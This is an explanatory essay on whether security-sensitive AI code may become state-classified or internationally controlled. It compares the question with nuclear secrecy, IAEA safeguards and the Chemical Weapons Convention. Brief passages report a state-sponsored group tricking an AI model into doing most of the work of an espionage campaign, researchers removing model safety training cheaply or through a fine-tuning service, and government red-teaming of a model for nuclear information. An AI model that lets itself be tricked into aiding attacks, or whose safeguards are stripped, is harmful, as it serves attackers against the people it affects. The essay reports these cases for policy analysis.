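# Will security-sensitive AI code move from open publication to state secrecy or international control?

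## What can be restricted, and by whom

Security-sensitive AI code is any training method, software, model or AI-made discovery whose spread could help someone carry out a serious attack, such as breaking into a power company's network or defeating the encryption that protects bank transfers. Until recently, the people who produced such work mostly decided whether to publish it. By contrast, governments keep the design of nuclear weapons secret by law, and international inspectors check what many states do with their uranium.

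According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government barred all foreign nationals from using two of the company's AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 12, and Anthropic responded that day by announcing that it was disabling both models for every customer. The National Security Agency (NSA), the main US code-breaking agency, was also considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry as of December 7, according to two unnamed sources in *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News.

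### Five things called "AI code"

Arguments about restricting "AI code" tend to go wrong early because the phrase covers at least five things that differ greatly in how easily people can copy them and whether anyone can get them back.

A published idea is a method described in words and formulas, such as a cheaper way to train a model. Anyone who reads it can copy it. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, points out that whoever shares information cannot later take it back or stop the recipient from passing it on.

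Training software is the program that turns such a method and a body of data into a model. It is as easy to copy as any other file, but whoever holds a copy still has to run the training to get a model. For leading models, this costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts.

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they are what all that spending produces. Anyone who has the file can run the model. If the developer lets anyone download it, the model is open-weight, and the release can't be undone. A hosting site can take the file down, which deters casual users, but other people keep the copies they have already downloaded. The developer's safeguards can often be removed too. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing,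 one of several similar results cited in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Theft would have much the same effect as release, though according to the safety report, no confirmed case was publicly known as of December 2025.

A developer can withdraw access to a running model because the user never receives the file. Under what Shevlane calls structured access, the developer keeps the model on its own servers and lets people send it requests through a controlled service. The developer can then require a login, monitor how people use the model, bar a user, or withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous. The recall in June 2026 showed how complete this control can be. Anthropic announced the shutdown on the day the order arrived. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported on June 30 that the Commerce Department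 had lifted the controls, which left the company free to offer the same models again. The control still has gaps, since researchers have stripped the protections from a closed model through the service its developer offered for customizing it.

A model's findings, such as an unknown flaw in a web browser or a result in cryptanalysis (the search for ways to break codes), can leak even if the model itself does not. A finding may fit on a page, and the person who copies it may need no special hardware to understand it. If the finding is mathematical, keeping it secret doesn't prevent others from discovering it independently. When Anthropic (2026) and its rival OpenAI disclosed weaknesses in internet encryption in a joint statement on December 5, they said the weaknesses "have always existed".

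Nearly everything in these five groups is dual-use, meaning that it serves both civilian and harmful purposes. A model that finds flaws in software helps both those who repair the software and those who attack it. Shevlane argues that a developer cannot publish just enough for the good uses, because users know either too little to use the technology at all or enough to do as they like with it. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers released without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because they worried about offensive output. Users could do nothing with the released version unless they found substitute code online, which gave them a fully working chatbot.

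### Four ways of controlling it

Under open publication, the authors decide what to release, and everyone can get it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out seven levels of access, from no outside access to the unconditional release of weights, data and code. Most models called "open source" fall short of the last level because their developers publish the weights but not the training code. Openness lets poorer laboratories study models they could never afford to train, and it lets outsiders look for flaws that the developer missed.

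A company can keep its weights and methods secret without any law. It can sell access to the model instead, and it can reverse that choice at any time. But this secrecy is only as strong as the company's own security. The safety report warns that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, and that companies do not see the classified threat intelligence that governments see.

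Governments can also restrict information by law. They can classify it, which makes it secret and limits it to people with a security clearance, or official permission to see such material. Officials may also insist on reading work before publication. Export controls require a government license before goods, software or technical knowledge go abroad, and US law also counts giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export (a "deemed export"). The June order followed that logic by covering Anthropic's own foreign employees. Clearances are common for private staff on sensitive government work, but Geo News notes that governments have rarely used them to restrict theoretical research.

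Review before publication raises the problem of prior restraint, a government order that stops speech before it reaches the public. Laws about speech more often let a court impose a penalty after publication, when outsiders can read the text and judge whether the government's concern was justified. Under a prior restraint, outsiders have to trust the official account of the danger.

Company secrecy and state secrecy overlap more than these definitions suggest. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported on December 6 that the Trump administration had asked AI companies to pause some of their work on the mathematics of encryption. He compared the NSA's quiet scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime". A company that pauses on request keeps a secret for the state without being legally required to, and there may be no published order for anyone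 to challenge.

International control means that states declare what they are doing, admit inspectors and follow shared rules. For AI, it is still only a proposal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives one reason for wanting it. It calls the misuse of open-weight models a matter of shared international interest, because the risks cross borders and nobody can undo a release. Countries without a leading AI company have a different reason. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue that these countries learned from the June order that the producing state can withdraw access within days, regardless of alliances.

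No system of control covers all five kinds of AI code. Export licensing can stop foreigners from using a running service, but it doesn't affect weights that people abroad have already downloaded. Classification can bind everyone in an American laboratory who knows of a finding, but not a mathematician in another country who works it out independently.

### The argument for treating AI like a weapon

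The case for handling some AI work as states handle weapons technology has four premises.

1. The work would help someone cause harm on a mass scale.
2. Withholding it slows attackers down.
3. Defenders gain less from its publication than attackers do.
4. Governments can enforce the restriction.

These four premises are supposed to show that governments should restrict the work, but all four have to be true of the same thing. People who talk loosely about "AI code" can easily miss this. They can support the premise about harm by pointing to what a finished model can do, and the premise about enforcement by pointing to the scarcity of advanced chips, then apply the conclusion to a mathematical paper that needed hardly any chips.

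The recorded harm is closer to serious crime than to mass destruction. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group tricked one of the company's models into doing an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work of spying on about thirty organizations. A few of the intrusions succeeded. This changes what a small team can attempt, but the harm is too small to support a comparison with nuclear weapons. A practical method for breaking the encryption in everyday use would come closer.

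Withholding AI research slows attackers only if they would not have had it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that publication matters most to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a piece of knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. Who is in that zone depends on what is published. An original insight helps strong teams that were already close to finding it. Code helps weaker groups more, since strong teams could rebuild it from the paper. Model weights help anyone who cannot afford to train the model.

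Shevlane and Dafoe give no weight to the familiar argument that someone else will publish the same thing next month. They write that researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. That seems a sensible rule for a profession with common norms, but it is much less useful to a government, which cannot decide for laboratories abroad. The security expert Christopher Soghoian made this point to Reuters about the NSA's plans: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

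Fields differ most on the premise about defenders. Programmers can often repair a software flaw within weeks and send the repair to every user automatically, so publishing the flaw after warning the maker tends to help defenders. In nuclear engineering, by contrast, publishing a centrifuge blueprint does not help anyone build a better bunker. Shevlane and Dafoe also describe a researcher who showed in 2003 how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one. Fixing that flaw meant replacing the locks in each building.

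They suspected that AI research would often resemble the locks, because AI can exploit social habits that no one can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. They tentatively concluded that publication would do net harm to security in a significant fraction of cases. Encryption falls somewhere in between. Post-quantum cryptography, which uses mathematics meant to withstand quantum computers, is available as a replacement, but installing it is slow. Even Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027.

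Enforcement usually relies on a chokepoint, a scarce and visible input through which governments can control a technology. The classic example is enriched uranium, and the candidate for AI is the advanced chip. Controlling chips works for restricting the training of large models but works badly for restricting ideas. Researchers developed about half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s (high-end Nvidia chips), according to an analysis cited in Scher (2026), *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. Scher judges clusters that small to be effectively undetectable. Testing whether an idea still works at full scale takes far more hardware, so it is easier to notice. Scher also expects a ban to deter most people, cutting research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative.

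Someone could grant all four premises and still reject the conclusion, because the premises concern only security. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately exclude publication's other benefits from their framework, including economic growth, scientific progress and the public's ability to see what laboratories are doing. A restriction that slightly reduces the danger might do more harm than good if it also reduces these benefits.

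### Five questions for each case

Nuclear, chemical, biological and cryptographic knowledge all offer precedents for AI, and they are comparable only if one asks the same things of each.

1. What exactly is controlled? A rule may cover a material, a file, a service, a person or a fact. The June order concerned who could use two models, whereas the NSA's reported proposals reach into research and its results.

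2. How many hold it? A secret shared by one team is a different object from a file on thousands of hard drives. For general hacking ability the number is growing. When British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced as an open model in July 2026, it broke through a simulated company network in one attempt out of ten, against six or seven for the strongest closed models, as Woodward and Rogoyski report.

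3. How soon do rivals rediscover it? Independent rediscovery, in which someone else reaches a secret result by their own work, sets the useful life of any secret. The safety report estimated in February 2026 that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones, and one of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Such figures measure general ability, which is a rough guide to any single discovery. It is suggestive that Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in encryption separately within a few months, although their statement leaves open whether these were the same weaknesses.

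4. Can anyone check compliance? Scher lists 28 possible methods, from rewards for whistleblowers to auditors who work full-time inside AI companies, and concedes that some are not ready for use. Most of them suit organizations that have declared themselves. A hidden project leaves inspectors dependent on informers and spies.

5. What do defenders lose? Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, argues that limits on the search for vulnerabilities could leave American consumers, businesses and the government itself more exposed. Cryptographers come to trust a system because many capable people have tried to break it and failed. If only those with clearances may try, everyone else has to rely on a test they cannot see.

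## Nuclear weapons: secret knowledge and inspected material

Governments have tried to stop the spread of nuclear weapons by keeping knowledge secret and by monitoring material. The best-documented attempt at secrecy is American and rests on the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Monitoring is mostly done by the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors measure uranium and plutonium. The two efforts have had very different results, so a comparison between AI and nuclear weapons is of little use unless it specifies which effort it refers to.

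### Physicists censor themselves

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, a process physicists soon called fission. If each split released enough neutrons to split further nuclei, the energy from this chain reaction might drive a power station or a bomb. According to *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of how people reacted to the discovery, it was common knowledge in 1939 that an enormously destructive bomb had come closer. But physicists could still hide the measurements that would show whether such a bomb could work.

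The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about chain reactions since 1933 and wanted to keep research on them secret. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, reconstructs his campaign from letters and interviews. On February 2, 1939, Szilard wrote from New York to Frédéric Joliot, who led the French work in Paris. He suggested that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject, and said he would cable if his colleagues agreed on anything. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, also wrote to Joliot but did not mention secrecy. Fermi had answered "Nuts!" when Szilard first raised the idea with him. No cable came for weeks, and in March the French group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

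Szilard and his friends then drew up a more careful scheme. Physicists would still send papers to journals to secure their claim to a discovery, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists backed the plan, and Niels Bohr went along with it despite his doubts. Fermi disliked it but agreed to follow the majority at Columbia, and he asked the *Physical Review* to hold the group's papers.

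Joliot refused in early April. His telegram cited an American press report that seemed to show the key result was already public, but the report concerned a side effect of fission too weak to sustain a chain reaction. He also refused because he believed in the open fellowship of scientists and doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact which, as far as he knew, only two refugees were promoting. Another reason was that his group needed to publish first to raise money for work on nuclear power. On April 22 the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper prompted physicists in Germany and Britain to alert their governments, and official research began in both countries.

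Self-censorship succeeded a year later, when the war had changed people's minds. The US government still wouldn't act, and in April 1940 an admiral told the uranium scientists to impose whatever censorship they thought necessary. That June Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin working through a National Research Council committee, asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His reviewers cleared the harmless ones, circulated the sensitive ones to a few researchers, and expected to publish these later with their original dates. Within weeks they controlled everything that American journals printed on fission, though no law required the journals to comply. Szilard had also proposed paying young physicists extra for not publishing, since they had not yet established reputations.

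At least one result that physicists withheld that year probably mattered a good deal. Fermi and Herbert Anderson had measured how few neutrons carbon absorbs, which meant that a reactor could use graphite, and Columbia kept the number secret at Szilard's urging. German physicists measured the same quantity, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never got enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That is plausible, but the benefit depended on a German error that nobody in New York could have counted on. Secrecy helped that error last longer, but it would have achieved nothing against a rival who had measured correctly.

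### What secrecy gave away, and what it slowed

Censorship stopped American journals from publishing papers on nuclear physics. Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that the papers had stopped and concluded that the United States had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one, according to a 1995 New York Review of Books review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb.

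Flerov's inference from the silence of the journals was one of several influences on the start of the Soviet program. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* describes it as unclear whether Stalin ever saw his letter. Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, had urged a military program more than a year before Flerov's letter, and Soviet intelligence obtained a British report that judged a bomb feasible. Still, Flerov's inference was correct, and he didn't need a spy to make it. Anyone who watches which subjects an AI company stops publishing on can reason the same way.

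Secrecy also slowed the people who practiced it. During the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb program, each worker learned only what the job required. In 1945 Szilard told the Senate that this rule had kept Americans from realizing in 1940 that they could make enough light uranium (the isotope uranium-235) for bombs. Without the rule, he thought, they would probably have had bombs before the invasion of Europe. Szilard was not a neutral witness, but Quist (2002) also finds that the rule significantly delayed progress at least once, in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of nuclear secrecy rules. Quist traces the rule to scientific administrators, who adopted it in 1940 to convince the armed services that academics could keep secrets.

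### How Restricted Data works

Congress made wartime secrecy permanent in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The first draft would have left basic science free and restricted only technical know-how. Legislators dropped this distinction because nobody could separate the two. One witness told senators that they ran into each other "in indescribable confusion". The final version restricted nearly all information about atomic energy, which it called Restricted Data.

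Since a new Act in 1954, the category has covered all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and on the use of such material to produce energy. Information that fits this definition is secret from the moment someone creates it, or "born classified", as officials call it. An official has to decide to make other American information secret, but in this category a decision is needed only to release it.

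The Atomic Energy Act's rules on Restricted Data apply no matter who created the information. A private citizen may work out such information alone but may not pass it to anyone without authorization, and a person without a clearance might even lose the right to keep it. It is a crime to share Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe it will be used to injure the country or give a foreign nation an advantage. The government can also ask a court to stop someone who is about to share it.

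The 1954 Act kept this structure but loosened the test for release. The government could previously release data only if publication would not adversely affect "the common defense and security". It can now release data that poses no "undue risk", and must keep reviewing what is still secret. Congress wanted companies to build power reactors, and President Eisenhower wanted to share reactor technology with friendly countries.

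Declassification has still been slow. The Defense Department long treated the past presence of retired weapons at closed American sites as secret, and such trivial facts delayed the release of whole documents, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Secrecy Policy Relaxed, a Bit*. The article also quotes Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, who said in 1989 that "Secrecy itself is more dangerous than the possession of atomic weapons".

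For decades the government mostly applied the law by making requests. In 1950 it asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of the physicist Hans Bethe's article on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine agreed and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s four companies stopped private research on centrifuges for enriching uranium when officials asked them to.

### The Progressive

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to classified documents and had pieced the design together from interviews and public sources. He wanted to show that nuclear secrecy was a sham that kept citizens out of the debate. On February 27 the editors sent the text to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details.

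Officials replied that much of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine declined, and the government sued on March 8. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin granted a preliminary injunction, a clear prior restraint that he believed was the first of its kind in the country's history.

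Warren's main difficulty was that Morland had used open sources. He answered that the article contained concepts he could not find in any public source, and that it took skill to pick out the relevant facts and combine them. Bethe supported the government on this point in a sworn statement. Warren accepted that nobody builds a hydrogen bomb in a basement and that a country would also need large, sophisticated industry, but he thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build one sooner. Finally, he compared the two mistakes he could make. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe press freedom, but someone could correct that later, whereas wrongly allowing it might lead to nuclear war.

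This last step persuaded the judge, but an argument from the size of the worst outcome can justify stopping almost any publication unless someone also asks how likely that outcome is and how much the publication adds to the likelihood. Warren addressed the second question, but his evidence came from experts who disagreed sharply about whether the article would speed up a foreign program. The statute was also open to dispute. An article in the New York Law Journal argues that Congress usually distinguishes between "communicating" a secret and "publishing" it, and that the Act bans only communicating.

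The case ended before a higher court could decide any of this. Warren heard the magazine's request to lift the injunction in a closed session on June 12, according to a later opinion from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin. Meanwhile, a researcher had found hydrogen bomb reports that officials had declassified by mistake on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico. On September 16 the *Press Connection*, a newspaper in Madison, printed a letter in which the amateur weapons historian Charles Hansen described much of the same design. The government dropped the suit the next day. The magazine ran Morland's article that November, according to *United States v. Progressive Inc*, an encyclopedia entry from Middle Tennessee State University.

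The injunction delayed publication by about six months. It also publicized the article and encouraged others to look for the same answer. A court can stop a known publisher from printing a known text, but it has no comparable power over people who are still working out the answer.

### Privately made secrets

The law had a longer-lasting effect on inventions for making bomb material. On June 26, 2001, the Secretary of Energy ruled that parts of SILEX, a privately developed process, were Restricted Data. SILEX can enrich uranium by using lasers to separate its isotopes, which are slightly different forms of the element. According to Quist, this was the first use of a 1998 regulation that requires the Secretary or the deputy to make such rulings personally and in writing.

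SILEX is apparently not the only private technology the government has classified in this way, though people sometimes describe it as such. The Federation of American Scientists made that claim and later published a correction. A Department of Energy official recalled at least one other case, also in laser separation, and a former official remembered that the government had classified some of a private company's work on laser fusion in the early 1970s. In 1972 the government told anyone working on isotope separation to report once they had shown that a process worked.

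That notice points to an exception in the "born classified" rule. Research on a new way to separate isotopes may begin in the open and becomes secret only when it shows a reasonable potential to produce practical quantities. Quist jokes that such information is classified when it reaches "adolescence". The exception is sensible because most early ideas fail and restricting all of them would stop research. But it relies on inventors to report their own work and on officials to recognize when an idea has become dangerous. Separating isotopes takes equipment and money, so officials had few inventors to watch.

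### Does the Act already cover AI models?

*AI "Born Secret"?*, a Princeton University analysis by Zhang and Henderson, argues that the Act may already apply to AI. A model that wrote out instructions for a nuclear weapon could be communicating Restricted Data, even if everything in its answer came from public sources. That follows the reasoning in *The Progressive*, where the danger came from combining facts in a new way. The Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, could order a developer to hand over what they need to evaluate a model's answers.

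Zhang and Henderson think open-weight models carry more legal risk than closed ones. A company can filter a closed model's answers, so perhaps only an answer that gets past the filter would count as secret. Filters on an open-weight model give no such protection. If users could extract weapons information from the weights, some or all of the weights might be Restricted Data from the moment training put the information there, and releasing them could be a crime.

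The law would still require intent or a "reason to believe" that harm would follow. Warren almost took it for granted that this requirement was met once he had decided that the article was dangerous. Zhang and Henderson observe that AI companies make prosecution easier when they warn in public that their models could soon pose nuclear risks. This gives companies a bad incentive, because a developer that says nothing about the danger looks more innocent than one that tests for it and publishes the results.

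All this is untested. Warren's ruling does not bind other courts, and courts have since disagreed about when computer code counts as speech. The boundary of Restricted Data is also partly secret, so a company without cleared staff cannot reliably tell which of its model's answers cross it. Morland had the same problem. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish thresholds and a clear procedure for developers. They also doubt whether restricting information is still the right tool if ordinary people can use models that reconstruct nuclear secrets. As early as 1976, John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a bomb on paper from public information.

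Little security-sensitive AI code contains nuclear information, so the Act gives no authority over most of it, such as a method for training models, a tool for breaking into computers or a result in cryptanalysis. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a legal study of licensing and classification, calls the Act a ready precedent for making AI research secret but finds that no agency currently has the power to do so. An agency that stretched an older law to cover AI would probably lose in court, since judges now expect clear permission from Congress on questions of such economic and political importance. The study also warns that a new secrecy law would be harder to enforce than the nuclear one, because an AI secret may be usable on widely available hardware, while a bomb requires material that is hard to get.

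### Testing models with the nuclear agency

Since April 2024 Anthropic has worked on the boundary problem with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency that maintains American warheads. NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous nuclear information from the company's Claude models in a secure environment. The company did not disclose what they found, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

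The partners then built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmless and worrying ones. NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a secrecy level low enough for Anthropic's staff to read. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and tested it on hundreds of artificial prompts. It used artificial prompts because it could not show NNSA its users' conversations and NNSA could not share classified examples. NNSA checked the results, and the two repeated the cycle. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported the launch that August.

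In the test, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the weapons queries and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 percent. This implies that nearly three quarters of the test prompts were harmful. In real use, almost all conversations are harmless, so even at a tiny false-alarm rate, false alarms would far outnumber real cases. When Anthropic ran the classifier on part of its traffic, it raised some false alarms after news from the Middle East led people to ask about nuclear weapons. A second program that read flagged conversations together classified them as discussion of current events.

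This seems a promising way for a company to obey a secret rule without learning the secret, but it depends on the company's consent and on its control of the servers. The government also uses the technology it is helping to police. In June 2026, NNSA announced Aires Tide, an experimental flight vehicle it had designed with AI to cut cost and time (NNSA, 2026).

### The plan to put uranium under international ownership

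Szilard, James Franck and other scientists at the University of Chicago who helped build the bomb never expected secrecy to last, and they wanted international control. According to CERN Courier, they told policymakers that the underlying ideas would get out and that many countries could make bombs if they could obtain fissionable material.

In March 1946 the State Department published the Acheson-Lilienthal report, a plan for international control of nuclear energy. It is named after Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who led a panel of consultants that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The consultants proposed that an international authority own or run every dangerous activity, from uranium mines to plants that made plutonium. Countries could keep safer things, such as small research reactors. The consultants did not trust inspectors to enforce a simple ban,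 because if countries ran their own enrichment plants, an inspector would have to prove that a lawful factory had an unlawful purpose. Under their plan, any national enrichment plant would be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations on June 14, 1946. He added swift punishment for violators, which the great powers could not veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban and destroy the weapons before setting up controls. At the end of December, ten members of the UN commission voted for the American plan and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Without Soviet consent, the plan went no further.

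According to the review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books, Stalin would have rejected Baruch's plan even if it had kept the veto, because he suspected that its purpose was a permanent American monopoly. He had already ordered a crash program to build a bomb. Congress probably made agreement harder that same summer by passing the law on Restricted Data, which sharply limited what Americans could share. Although people often blame the plan's failure on Baruch's insistence on removing the veto, better wording would not have resolved the dispute, because each side wanted the other to give up its advantage first.

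### Counting plutonium

The system that emerged was more modest. The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. Under the treaty, the five countries that had tested weapons before 1967 could keep them but promised to negotiate toward disarmament. The other members promised not to build any and to accept the agency's inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Countries still own their mines, plants and reactors, so inspectors face the problem that Lilienthal's consultants wanted to avoid.

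Inspection starts when a member without nuclear weapons declares to the agency what nuclear material it has, where the material is, and how each plant is laid out. The member then keeps accounts of the material and reports each transfer. Inspectors check these accounts by counting fuel rods, weighing containers and taking samples. They also leave seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved material between visits.

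The agency measures its task in "significant quantities", each roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a first bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. For plutonium, this is 8 kilograms. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 percent uranium-235, it is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. That amount is contained in about 28 kilograms of uranium at 90 percent enrichment, or 125 kilograms at 20 percent. Natural uranium is only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, so a typical enrichment plant has to process around six tonnes of it to make one significant quantity at 90 percent. Doing this in secret would require hiding a lot of ore, machinery and electricity use.

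Suppose that a fuel factory starts the year with 120 kilograms of plutonium, receives 300 and ships 280. It should end the year with:

120 + 300 − 280 = 140 kilograms

If inspectors measure 139 kilograms, one kilogram is unaccounted for. That is an eighth of a significant quantity, and measurement error may well explain it. If they measure 131, the 9-kilogram gap exceeds one significant quantity, and they have to find out where the material went. For plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is almost ready for a weapon, the agency aims to detect such a loss within about a month.

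Plutonium is harder to account for at larger plants. A plant that separates 8,000 kilograms a year, with a measurement error of 1 percent, has an uncertainty of 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Bookkeeping alone would not reveal a small theft there, so the agency relies more heavily on cameras and on-site inspectors. Critics add that a skilled designer needs less than 8 kilograms of plutonium to make a bomb; the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6.

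Even so, the method has one great advantage in that plutonium taken from a store is no longer there. Copying a model's weights, however, leaves the original file in place, so no inventory will show a loss.

### What inspectors caught and missed

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty early, and during the 1980s inspectors regularly and correctly confirmed that its declared material was in place. But Iraq was also running a large secret program to enrich uranium, some of it at the same site outside Baghdad that they were visiting. Their job was to check what Iraq had declared, and they had little power to look elsewhere. The program came to light after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider access.

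Iraq had mainly enriched uranium by electromagnetic separation, which the Manhattan Project had used and the United States had abandoned as wasteful. Iraqi engineers drew on American reports declassified decades earlier. They had not yet made enough enriched uranium for a bomb, so after invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq planned to seize the highly enriched reactor fuel that inspectors were monitoring and turn it into a weapon between their visits. The Gulf War interrupted this plan. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency introduced a voluntary additional agreement under which countries declare more of their activities and inspectors may visit more places and take samples there.

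Inspectors succeeded in detecting plutonium work that North Korea had not declared. In 1992 the country declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the laboratory, and the chemistry of the traces showed that North Korea had separated plutonium several times over several years. In 1993 the agency asked to see two sites where it suspected North Korea had hidden the waste. North Korea refused and threatened to leave the treaty. A deal with the United States froze its reactor from 1994, but North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002. It announced its withdrawal from the treaty the following month and tested a bomb in 2006.

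Better inspection tools would have helped the International Atomic Energy Agency only in Iraq, where it was looking in the wrong places. In North Korea it found the discrepancy within months, but no government was willing to accept the consequences of forcing the country to resolve it.

### Was it secrecy or scarcity?

The Soviet Union is the best test of the common claim that secrecy kept the bomb from spreading, because it had stolen much of the secret. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for Moscow, sent a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. The first Soviet test came on August 29, 1949, after a crash program that took about as long as the Manhattan Project. Much of that time went into finding uranium, producing very pure graphite and building a reactor to make plutonium. The experimental reactor started in December 1946, four years after Fermi's, and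 the production reactor did not start until June 1948.

The comparison is imperfect because the Soviet Union was poorer than the United States and had just fought a devastating war, so it might have taken much longer without the stolen design. Its physicists also had to check everything Fuchs sent, in case it was wrong or a trap. But General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project and cared more about secrecy than almost anyone, reached the same conclusion. He told the Senate in 1945 that the hardest task had been obtaining the uranium or plutonium, not building the bomb once the material was available.

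Later cases fit his judgment. Between 1964 and 1967, the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and they produced a credible design. Libya bought bomb drawings from the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, but when it gave up its program in 2003, it had far too little enriched uranium to use them. Even the hydrogen bomb did not stay secret from a rival for long. The Soviet Union tested a design similar to the American one in 1955, about three years after the first American test and without known help from spies. In the decades since Morland's article appeared, only India and North Korea have announced hydrogen bomb tests, both after building their own supply of bomb material.

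Secrecy did matter for knowledge of how to make the material. Khan had worked for a Dutch company in the 1970s and took designs for uranium centrifuges home with him. The stolen designs saved years of engineering and gave Pakistan a route to the bomb, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Iraq's use of old American reports also suggests that secrecy about production methods mattered. If secrecy slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, it probably did so mostly by protecting methods like SILEX and the centrifuge, and much less by hiding how a bomb works.

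If advanced chips are to AI what uranium is to the bomb, the closest match to a centrifuge design would be a secret method for managing without large numbers of chips.

A shortage of weapons material also does not fully explain why some countries have no nuclear weapons. Japan has capable engineers, a large nuclear industry and several tonnes of separated plutonium under inspection, enough for hundreds of bombs by the International Atomic Energy Agency's measure. It has chosen not to build any, partly because the United States has promised to defend it.

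## Chemical weapons: open chemistry and controlled use

The Atomic Energy Act restricts what people may know about nuclear weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, leaves chemists free to study poisons and publish what they find, but bans making or keeping poisons as weapons. Governments may keep their own weapons research secret, though the treaty doesn't require it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out the treaty. By November 2025 the treaty had 193 members, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025). Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are not members.

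### A ban that depends on purpose

Chemical weapons are hard to ban simply by listing the poisons, because chemists could get around a list by inventing something new, and many poisons are ordinary industrial goods. Chlorine, for example, killed soldiers in the First World War, and water companies use it to disinfect drinking water.

The drafters therefore wrote what lawyers call the general purpose criterion. Any toxic chemical or precursor (an ingredient for making one) counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, or law enforcement. The treaty text published by the OPCW allows this exception only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* also counts civilian equipment as a chemical weapon if someone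 uses it, or intends to use it, for that purpose.

The rule covers poisons that nobody has invented yet. It also lets inspectors measure the size of a stock, which helps because they can't observe intent directly. For example, a laboratory that tests gas masks can justify holding a few grams of nerve agent but not several tonnes.

Members also promise not to help anyone else do what the treaty forbids, and they must pass laws that bind private people and companies. By November 2025, 131 members had comprehensive laws, and 62 had partial laws or none. Prosecutors in roughly a third of member countries may therefore be unable to enforce the whole ban against a private chemist.

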